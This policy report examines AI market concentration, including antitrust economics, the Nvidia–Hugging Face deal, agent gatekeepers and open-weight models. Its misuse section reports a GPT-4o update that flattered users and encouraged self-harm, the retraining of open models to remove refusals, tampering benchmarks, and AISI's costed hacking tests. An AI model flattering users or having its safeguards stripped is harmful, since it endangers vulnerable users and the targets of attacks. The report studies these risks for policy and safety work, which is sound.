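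They express the country's welfare with AI, relative to its welfare without it, as a product of three terms:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

Here *m* is the cost of making one unit in the AI-using sector, φ is the access fee, *F* is a firm's other fixed cost, and *Y* is national income. The subscript 0 means without AI, and 1 means with it. The symbol α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between that sector's products. The first term measures the gain from lower costs, the second measures the loss of variety, and the third measures the change in income, including money that leaves the country in fees.

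In this invented example of how the fees work, α is 0.5 and σ is 3. The old method cost 1.00 per unit before AI arrived and now costs 0.95 because displaced workers accept lower wages. The last column is the product of the first two terms and leaves out income.

| Situation | Cost per unit | Access fee | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing AI suppliers | 0.60 | None | 29% |
| Monopolist charging both fees | 0.85 | One-quarter of *F* | 2.6% |
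| Monopolist after a ban on access fees | 0.95 | None | 2.6% |

The ban achieves nothing in this example because the monopolist can use either one fee or two to charge firms until they are indifferent between AI and the old method. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend restraining both fees, through competition or regulation, and helping displaced workers into productive jobs in fields such as health care and education.

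The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes a foreign supplier whose profits leave the country, which fits Italy or Kenya better than the United States. It also assumes that adoption is all or nothing. If a higher price slowed adoption, some workers would keep their jobs for longer. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that an AI company concerned with stable employment should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its product would displace people on low incomes. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which sells AI, though the result does not depend on that. Neither paper settles whether cheap AI is good for displaced workers, but Athey and Scott Morton give a good reason to consider wages as well as prices when judging an AI monopoly.

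### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gives the price as $12,930,300,000 and says that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million. Estrada (2026) calculates that Nvidia is paying about 86 times that amount and concludes that it wants the site mainly for its central place in open-source AI.

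Nvidia mostly sells chips and Hugging Face mostly hosts models, so a market-share test would show the deal adding little or nothing to the HHI in either market. The concern is foreclosure, because Nvidia could make Hugging Face work best with Nvidia chips, which would make it harder for developers who use the site to switch to chips from AMD or Google.

With control of Hugging Face, Nvidia could favor its own chips without banning anything. It could test each new model on them first, make them the default for running it, or delay fixes for rival hardware. Fortune (2026) describes an industry debate over whether developers would then design models for Nvidia's chips because launching on them would be easiest. Rival chipmakers may also have to share technical details with Hugging Face before a product launch, and those details would now reach Nvidia, their competitor.

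If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it would have a strong incentive to make the site favour its own chips. Even if this drove away every paying customer and eliminated Hugging Face's $150 million of revenue, Nvidia could make up the loss with about $214 million of extra chip sales, assuming a profit margin of 70 per cent. That is roughly a thousandth of its annual sales. But users could take their open-weight models elsewhere, and if the site became known for favouring one chipmaker, it could lose the community that made it worth buying.

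The high price also has a more innocent explanation. Open models run on chips, and Nvidia sells most of the advanced ones, so it could profit from making open models more popular without treating any rival unfairly.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and clouds, and not require customers to use Nvidia's computing. He also says that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, approached him about a sale. According to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026), Delangue had earlier called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

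The pledges rule out the crudest ways of shutting out rivals. They do not promise that rival chips will get the same speed and placement as Nvidia's, or fixes at the same time, and the announcement names no outside monitor or penalty. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the promise of neutrality will become the central issue in the reviews.

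The US Justice Department has begun asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan, who cites Reuters. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. An inquiry is an early step and may lead to nothing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department still has time to sue before the companies combine.

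Europe has a harder problem because its merger thresholds are based on sales, not price, so a company worth $13 billion can still fall below them. Bologa explains that the European Commission can normally review a deal only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million. An alternative test lowers this to €100 million but adds conditions in individual countries, and Hugging Face could pass it only if most of its sales were in the EU.

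National authorities can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the European Commission. Since a September 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court, the Commission may no longer accept a referral from a country that lacks the power to examine the deal under its own law (*Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court*). MLex counts nine EU countries with "call-in" powers to review deals below their usual thresholds, and another 12 that expect to get them.

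Nvidia is challenging the use of those powers in a case about an earlier purchase. It agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software shares out work among AI chips. Italy called in the deal and referred it to the European Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024. Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* argued that the approval would help Nvidia strengthen its dominance. Nvidia sued despite the approval, to establish that the Commission should never have reviewed the deal.

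The EU's General Court is due to decide Nvidia's case on 16 December 2026. Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in power is too vague and discretionary to support a referral, and that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025).

If Nvidia loses on both points, a country with call-in powers could try to refer the Hugging Face deal to the European Commission. If it wins on the first, the Commission could lose this route to reviewing acquisitions of many small but important companies, and national authorities would have to act separately. If it wins only on timing, the route would stay open, but the ruling might still matter for the Hugging Face deal because Nvidia announced it three months ago. *Catch Me If You Can*, by the law firm Weil, notes that the losing side could appeal.

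Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the deal. They fear that Europe could end its dependence on American models but become dependent on Nvidia's chips. Bologa reports this as a concern about strategic autonomy as well as competition. The case for an investigation is strong because Nvidia could easily favour its own chips, but the case for blocking the deal is weaker until someone shows how hard it would be for developers to leave.

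### Google, cloud computing and AI agents

A US court has already applied a search monopoly case to generative AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, but barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app. Google may still pay for non-exclusive placement. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Mehta gave the rise of AI chatbots as one reason for restraint, because they had begun to compete with Google in a way that ordinary search engines had not.

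Regulators have investigated cloud computing but issued fewer orders there. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that exit fees and Microsoft's software licences made switching harder. It recommended considering special rules for both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether to treat their cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes extra duties on the largest platforms.

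Researchers funded by the European AI & Society Fund to study market power see the cloud as the centre of the problem. The Fund's *AI & Market Power* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control the cloud, dominate the distribution of models and influence start-ups through investment. It warns that time to act is running out, because customers find it harder to switch providers over time and the evidence authorities need is shrinking. That urgency is hard to assess without a measure of how quickly switching costs are rising. The paper also warns that "sovereign AI" programmes, in which governments pay for national AI, can end up sending public money to the same three companies, which is useful for any government to know before it signs a cloud contract.

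AI agents may create the next dispute. In the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026), Colville warns that a few companies could control the main way people use digital services. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, Colville writes. Google's assistant can draw on 29 of the company's own products, and Microsoft's on 18. An independent agent without access to a user's email, calendar and phone would have trouble competing.

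A dominant AI agent could charge shops high commissions, steer users towards advertisers or use personal data to charge each customer the most they would pay. Colville accepts that competition would reduce these risks if people could easily change agents. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* proposes the more basic rule that an agent should either serve its user or make clear that it serves a company.

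*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* warns that phone and software companies could block rival agents, and that agents could become gatekeepers themselves. It considers the first danger more immediate. That seems right, since there are six large companies in the agent market but only two main phone operating systems. A piece in Lawfare argues more hopefully that agents could weaken today's platforms by acting for users against them. This could happen only if the platforms let outside agents in, so authorities have good reason to deal with access first.

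### Breaking companies up or regulating their behaviour

A structural remedy separates businesses or stops them from combining, while a conduct remedy sets rules for how a company behaves without breaking it up. The main disputes in AI could lead to either kind.

| Concern | Structural remedy | Conduct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Block the purchase | Require equal treatment of rival chips, with an outside monitor |
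| Cloud companies' stakes in developers | Make them sell the stakes | Ban exclusivity and the sharing of confidential plans |
| Google's control of distribution | Make it sell Chrome | Ban exclusive contracts and require data sharing |
| Cloud companies that also sell models | Separate the two businesses | Require the same prices and access for rival models |
| Phone companies' own agents | Separate agents from operating systems | Give rival agents the same access to phone functions |

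Structural remedies remove the motive for favouritism. If Nvidia does not own Hugging Face, it has less power over how the site treats AMD, and nobody has to check the site's code for bias. But a break-up also ends any benefit of combining the businesses, and it is hard to reverse. The new company may also struggle, since an independent Chrome, for example, would have to replace the support it gets from Google.

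Conduct remedies can preserve those benefits, and regulators can adjust them as technology changes. Their weakness is that the company still has a motive to disadvantage rivals and usually knows more than its regulator. Athey and Scott Morton's model shows how a firm can respond to a limit on one charge by raising another. It could also lower quality, for instance by offering rivals equal prices but slower service.

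Conduct rules also need a government willing to enforce them. Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express 'Grave Concern'* describes a protest against the European Commission's reported decision to delay fining Google's parent company under the DMA. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that the law reflects an older idea of digital markets and could soon be out of date for AI agents.

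The choice between structural remedies and conduct rules depends partly on timing. Structural remedies are most attractive before a merger closes, because blocking a merger is much easier than splitting up a company later. Conduct rules suit problems that an outsider can test, such as whether a rival AI agent can read a phone's calendar. Favouritism in the design of a chip or model is harder to detect, so the case for separation is stronger there. The measured results of past remedies, covered in a later section, also matter to this choice.

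### Speed and investment

Competition cases can take years, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020 and got its remedy almost five years later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed the market the judge was trying to repair. France's investigation of Nvidia became public with a raid in 2023 and was almost complete in July 2026, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

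The slowness of competition cases matters less in some layers of the AI industry than in others. A lead in models can disappear within months, so a long case about the best model may end after the problem has gone. Some advantages in other layers have lasted almost twenty years, and a five-year case can still be useful against them. Nvidia released CUDA, the software that helps keep customers on its chips, in 2007, and Google has been the default search engine on iPhones since the first iPhone came out that year.

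Authorities also have faster methods. They can stop a merger before it takes effect, or impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while a case continues. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that would have excluded rival AI chatbots starting in January 2026. An interim order may turn out to be wrong, because the authority acts before it has all the evidence, but without one, a rival that loses access for three years may go out of business before it wins its case.

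Anti-monopolists often blame weak enforcement more on regulators' hesitation than on procedure. In *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, the AI Now Institute criticizes European regulators for repeatedly saying they were monitoring AI partnerships and then closing their inquiries. More staff would not fix that, but clearer rules about which partnerships count as mergers might.

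A more serious objection is that enforcement could discourage investment. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) rejects the idea that large companies automatically reduce innovation. Training models and building data centres costs so much that only companies expecting large profits may try. Investors may also put less early money into an AI start-up if they believe that no large company could buy it. Athey and Scott Morton, who favour stronger competition, accept that limiting monopoly profits too severely could weaken the incentive to develop frontier AI.

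Investigations alone do not appear to have discouraged Nvidia. It made the Groq and Hugging Face deals, worth about $33 billion together, while the Justice Department was already examining its conduct. But this is weak evidence of how investors would respond to an actual break-up. The effect on investment also depends on the remedy. A ban on exclusive contracts would not limit how many data centres a company can build, while an order to sell stakes in model developers could cut off some of those developers' funding.

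Some supporters of enforcement would welcome less investment of that kind. The Tech Policy Press article argues that making companies unwind their shareholdings in one another would partly deflate an AI bubble before the public has to pay for a crash. It accepts part of the objection, but treats the lost investment as inflated by circular deals. Whether reducing that investment would be a benefit depends on how much of the spending would have produced something useful, which nobody can yet measure well.

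A crash could concentrate the AI industry. Wheeler (2026) compares AI with the railways in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* and warns that dominant firms could absorb weaker rivals after a collapse. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also describes consolidation as likely after a bust, but adds that open-weight models could preserve some of the benefits for others. A regulator might have to choose between letting a failing developer close and letting Amazon, Google or Microsoft buy it. Merger law already allows some rescues of failing firms if no buyer less harmful to competition is available. Authorities could prepare by deciding now what evidence they would need to show that nobody else was willing to buy the firm.

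## Widening access through open models, public computing and shared data

Competition law tries to restrain the largest AI companies. Another approach leaves them as they are and helps everyone else do without them. Its supporters believe that power spreads when a hospital, university or start-up can run, study and build AI without anyone's permission. Some want developers to publish their models, some want governments to pay for computing and models, and others want data owners to keep control of their data and charge AI companies to use it.

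Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an AI industry open letter, 25 companies and other organisations argue that open weights create competition among chipmakers, clouds and applications as well as among model developers. They also argue that customers with their own copy of a model avoid being locked in to one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

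A developer sets the price of a model that only it can run. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer also can't cut off a customer who has a copy, or change the model that customer's product is built on.

### What developers release and what it costs to run

An open-weight release normally contains the model's parameters, the code needed to run it and a licence, but rarely the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also requires an account of the training data in its definition of open-source AI. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplied one. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data also fell from 79.3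 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

People who have only a model's weights can run it and retrain it for their own purposes. But they can't rebuild it from scratch or find out whose work went into it, and they depend on the developer for the next version.

Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one is expensive. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each takes 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, nearly all that a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has. Engineers can compress the parameters further, usually with some loss of quality.

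A hospital group renting such a server for $3 per chip per hour would pay about $210,000 a year, however little it used the machine. If an outside company ran the same model for $2 per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage), that sum would buy 105 billion tokens. Renting the server therefore saves money only if the group needs more than about 290 million tokens a day, though it might pay extra to keep patients' records private. Smaller users will usually do better to pay a host to run an open model. They still depend on a supplier, but they can switch to another that runs the same model.

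Models that run on cheaper hardware are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. But *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reported in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

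A survey of developers in Mozilla's report suggests that running open models is a bigger obstacle than their quality. More developers used open models than closed ones (79 per cent against 71 per cent), but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Among respondents, 27 per cent were concerned about high infrastructure costs, while 17 per cent thought the models performed too poorly.

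### How far open models trail the frontier

The best open model is now about three months behind the best public closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had since raised the top score to 368.

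The gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the test, according to other measurements by Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute in the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the testers compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, best American open model | December 2026 | 6 months |
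| General ability, average over the period | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability, AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking ability, Epoch AI's index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The gap has shown no clear trend over the past two years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The gap grows by a day for every day without a new open release, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by December.

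Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the difference in ability can grow. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The leading closed model can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the leading open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8.

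These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A gap of only three months is good for companies buying AI, but open weights do little about exclusive access to an unreleased model.

### How much people use open models

Customers were slow at first to switch to open models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Closed models accounted for 80 per cent of tokens and more than 95 per cent of revenue, although they cost six times as much as open models on average and performed only about 10 per cent better.

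Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Switching them all would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. The typical saving of about 70 per cent, applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market, comes to $24.8 billion. Under other assumptions, the total ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

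According to MIT Sloan, the data cover less than 1 per cent of the market and only May to September 2025. More importantly, the calculation leaves out security, support, reliability and the cost of switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and don't assume customers were irrational. The $24.8 billion is probably better read as a rough estimate of what everything the benchmarks omit is worth to customers than as money they wasted.

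Since then, use on OpenRouter has shifted sharply towards open models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, according to Mozilla. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts open models' share at 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could classify. But Tunguz, an investor, also says open models remain a fraction of overall use. Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because its customers are unrepresentative and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere.

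Revenue has probably shifted much less than use. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, a 31 per cent share of tokens would account for about 73 per cent of customers' spending.

Downloads give a broader picture, though many people download models they barely use. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that Nvidia is buying. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022, but by 2025 developers outside the top 20 accounted for more than half. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the shares of the ten leading developers imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at most about 570, far below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the American merger guidelines.

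That figure makes the market look more dispersed than it is. The leading "developer", with 16.4 per cent, was a community that repackages other people's models so that they run on ordinary computers. Such groups make models easier to use but can't produce new ones. Crediting each download to the company that trained the original model would probably give a higher HHI.

### Whether openness helps the largest companies

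*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) accepts that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argues that this is not enough to spread power. Training a large model still takes computing that few companies own, costly data and a great deal of human labour. The main software for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. When outsiders adopt and improve a large company's tools, the company gets free work that it can easily build into its own products. The paper also argues that companies invoke openness when they lobby against regulation.

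The companies that support open weights fit this argument. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft rents out computing. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, later signed Nvidia's letter too, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). They might not have signed if they had expected open models to ruin them. Still, a policy can help both Nvidia and its customers. The download figures also suggest that releasing models openly doesn't reliably protect a company, since Meta did so with Llama and still lost ground.

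The Future of Life Institute doubts openness partly for a similar reason, that its benefits often go to those with the most resources. The hospital group's costs show why. Anyone may download Ergo, but a village clinic can't keep a server busy all day as a large company can.

Openness can also create a new dependence on China. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten were Chinese. The Chinese government's support has mattered a great deal to these models, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that it may not continue. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping praised openness but also called for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these aims. The United States had not banned Chinese open models by October 2026, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight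 Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower limits, including bans on government purchases.

American developers of closed models also have some influence over the gap, because they can try to block distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, part of the open models' progress depends on access to closed ones. Anthropic added new technical barriers to distillation in October 2026, and if these work, the gap could widen.

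People could keep using the copies of open models they already have despite a ban in Beijing or better defences in San Francisco, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

### Public computing and public models

If a few companies own the computing power and choose which models to release, governments could buy computing power and train models themselves. The best-known government programmes differ greatly in size and purpose.

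The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give American researchers computing, data and models that their universities can't afford. In 2023, its planners asked for $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot in January 2024. The pilot relied partly on donations from companies whose lead it was supposed to narrow. Nvidia contributed computing and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits.

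The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with help for start-ups and researchers. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites, and it plans several much larger "gigafactories". Current AI, a partnership that France, foundations and companies launched in 2025, pays for public-interest AI projects. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built a public model, Apertus, and released it in September 2025 with its weights, training code and data.

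| Programme or company | Money | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years (proposed) | Time on government machines and donated credits in the pilot |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers | Up to about 25,000 chips at a site |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion (planned) | About 100,000 chips each |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch; goal of $2.5 billion over five years | No large computer of its own at launch |
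| Apertus | About $13 million to rent equivalent computing | About 6 × 10²⁴ operations |
| OpenAI | About $7 billion on computing in 2024 alone | About 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5 |

The Apertus figures are estimates. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A modern chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in practice, so training would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million at $3 an hour. Epoch AI's GPT-5 figure is speculative, and the OpenAI budget is also an outside estimate.

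A public AI factory with 25,000 chips could repeat the Apertus training run in about a week, or complete a run the size of GPT-5's in about 11 weeks if it did nothing else. But public centres exist to serve many users, and a government that gave its whole machine to one model for that long would have to turn the others away.

More computing alone wouldn't be enough. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than Apertus used. Yet Kimi scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, while Apertus was far behind the frontier models. Moonshot may have had better data, more experienced staff or help from distillation. Final training runs are also only part of the computing a developer uses. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 seems to have gone to experiments and unreleased models.

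The difference in money is harder to overcome. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. If Current AI raised its full $2.5 billion, it would have about $500 million a year, roughly what Anthropic takes in every three days.

Public programmes therefore seem better suited to work that companies neglect than to competing to build the strongest model. Researchers can use public computing to test companies' models independently. With Apertus, they can also trace a model's behaviour to its training data, which covered more than 1,000 languages, many with too few speakers to interest a company. These programmes help people study and build AI, but they don't yet give a government or university much leverage over a frontier developer. Most of the chips in public computing systems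 also still come from Nvidia.

### Data that stays with its owners

Owners of data usually lose control of it when they hand over a copy. For example, an AI company that has trained on a newspaper's archive has little reason to pay for it again. OpenMined's pay-per-query design is meant to avoid this.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant about a local planning dispute. The assistant sends a query to the local newspaper's server. Software there checks whether the AI company has permission, searches the archive and returns only the relevant answer. It then records the query and charges the company. The newspaper can raise its price or refuse further queries at any time, whereas a one-off sale would have ended its control.

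A small owner might still earn very little. At one cent per query, a local paper with 2 million queries a year would receive $20,000, while a national paper with 500 million would receive $5 million. The AI company would also choose which archives its assistant consults. If that assistant answered most people's questions, the company could push the price down by making newspapers compete to be included.

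Payment for training data could even protect the largest developers. They trained their existing models on huge amounts of material before many owners began to charge or block them, but a new company would have to pay from the start. A rule that applied only to future use would raise the new company's costs and let the largest developers keep the models they had already trained. Charging for queries avoids part of this problem, because established companies need fresh information too.

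Data owners have the most bargaining power when nobody else has similar data. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. A company can't easily replace those recordings with text from the web, though it could easily replace a newspaper's report of a football match. Paying per query is likely to work best for data that is hard to replace, such as medical records or specialist archives, and worst for ordinary news.

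### The risk of misuse

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why open models need different safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, block dangerous requests and ban customers. People who download an open model can switch off these filters and retrain the model not to refuse requests.

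Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also count thousands of open text models that people have altered to disable safeguards.

Hacking may be the next serious problem. AISI found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of recent open models. A simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

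Nvidia's letter acknowledges that a model cannot be recalled once it is released. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and repair flaws in an open system. Amodei doubts that this holds in every field. He expects attackers to have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but he says he opposes banning them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

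The evidence partly supports both sides. Independent security researchers benefit from open models, and closed companies can miss flaws in their own. But defenders must patch every machine, while attackers need only one that is still vulnerable, so giving both the same access may still favor attackers. The risk of a particular release depends on how much harm it adds to what people could already do. A model slightly weaker than one already available for download adds very little, but the first open model with a dangerous new ability could add a lot.

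AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This conflicts directly with the aim of dispersing power, because a shorter gap weakens the leading companies' advantage but also gives hospitals, banks and software makers less time to protect themselves.

### Safeguards that survive tampering, and gradual release

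Researchers have tried to build safeguards into the model itself. The most promising method, tested in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Users can easily remove a model's refusals, but teaching it the missing science takes more work.

Filtering of this kind takes little computing. One system described by Casper and colleagues used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. In several experiments, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. But an attempt with gpt-oss did not work, and Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on details that developers often don't publish. Filtering seems to help when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, and to fail with narrow topics or general tendencies such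 as refusing requests. A user could also give the model some of the missing information later.

The method may therefore help most with biological risks, which worry Amodei most. It is much less promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge, and a model that never learned how software fails would be little help in repairing it.

Other researchers train models to resist later changes. Until recently nobody could say how well this worked, because each team chose its own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some of which had special defences. This should make exaggerated claims easier to spot. But Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering require more of both. That would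 stop some careless or poorly funded people, but probably not a government.

Developers can also release models in stages. A developer first offers a model through its own service, watches how people use it and lets outsiders test it, then publishes the weights only if the results are acceptable. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 some time before it published the weights, and a delay like that could give testers time to examine a model while the developer can still change its plans.

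Trusted access gives a powerful model, or its weights, only to approved people such as security teams and university researchers. This gives defenders a head start and limits misuse. But whoever decides whom to trust gains power, and if developers decide, they may leave out critics and competitors. An independent panel with published criteria and a right of appeal would be better, but applicants would still need permission, which open weights were meant to make unnecessary.

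Governments have not settled on an approach. An August 2026 White House plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models exempts open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). An exemption makes sense for weak models, open or closed, because testing costs could drive out small developers. It is hard to justify for the strongest open models, because a mistake with them cannot be undone.

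### Telling a shift of power from wider adoption

Downloads and token counts show that people have adopted open models, but not whether users can refuse a supplier's terms or replace the supplier, as dispersing power would require. The best evidence would come from watching what happens when a supplier does something its customers dislike.

In August 2026, for example, DeepSeek raised its prices for generating text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, other companies can host its models and charge less. If most customers moved to those hosts within weeks, the open weights took pricing power away from DeepSeek. If they stayed and paid the higher prices, they had the legal right to leave but little practical ability to do so. OpenRouter's records of which host served each request could help show whether customers moved.

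Researchers could run a similar test by following businesses that lose access to a closed model, and recording how long each took to move to an open one, what the move cost and how much worse its product became. A week's disruption would mean the closed model's developer had little hold over its customers. If several businesses failed, access to an open model had not been enough to protect them.

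Researchers should also count the organisations that can train a strong model from scratch, separately from those that only adapt or host one. A market with a thousand hosts and two developers could offer low prices for years, then stop improving when both developers stopped publishing their models. If one major open developer stopped publishing and the best open models stayed about three months behind the best closed ones, the supply would be reasonably secure. If the lag grew by about a day each day, it would mean that everyone else had been depending on that developer.

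Profits would also be useful evidence. If open models force closed developers to cut their margins, users get some of the gain. But if most of the savings end up as higher profits for chipmakers and cloud companies, Widder, Whittaker and West are largely right.

The Future of Life Institute said it wanted to fund work on when open source has reduced or increased the concentration of power, but none of the nine projects it describes addresses that question. A small team with access to hosting records and a few dozen business customers could probably begin to answer it for less than the institute's usual minimum of $100,000.

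## Preventing a small group from taking lasting control

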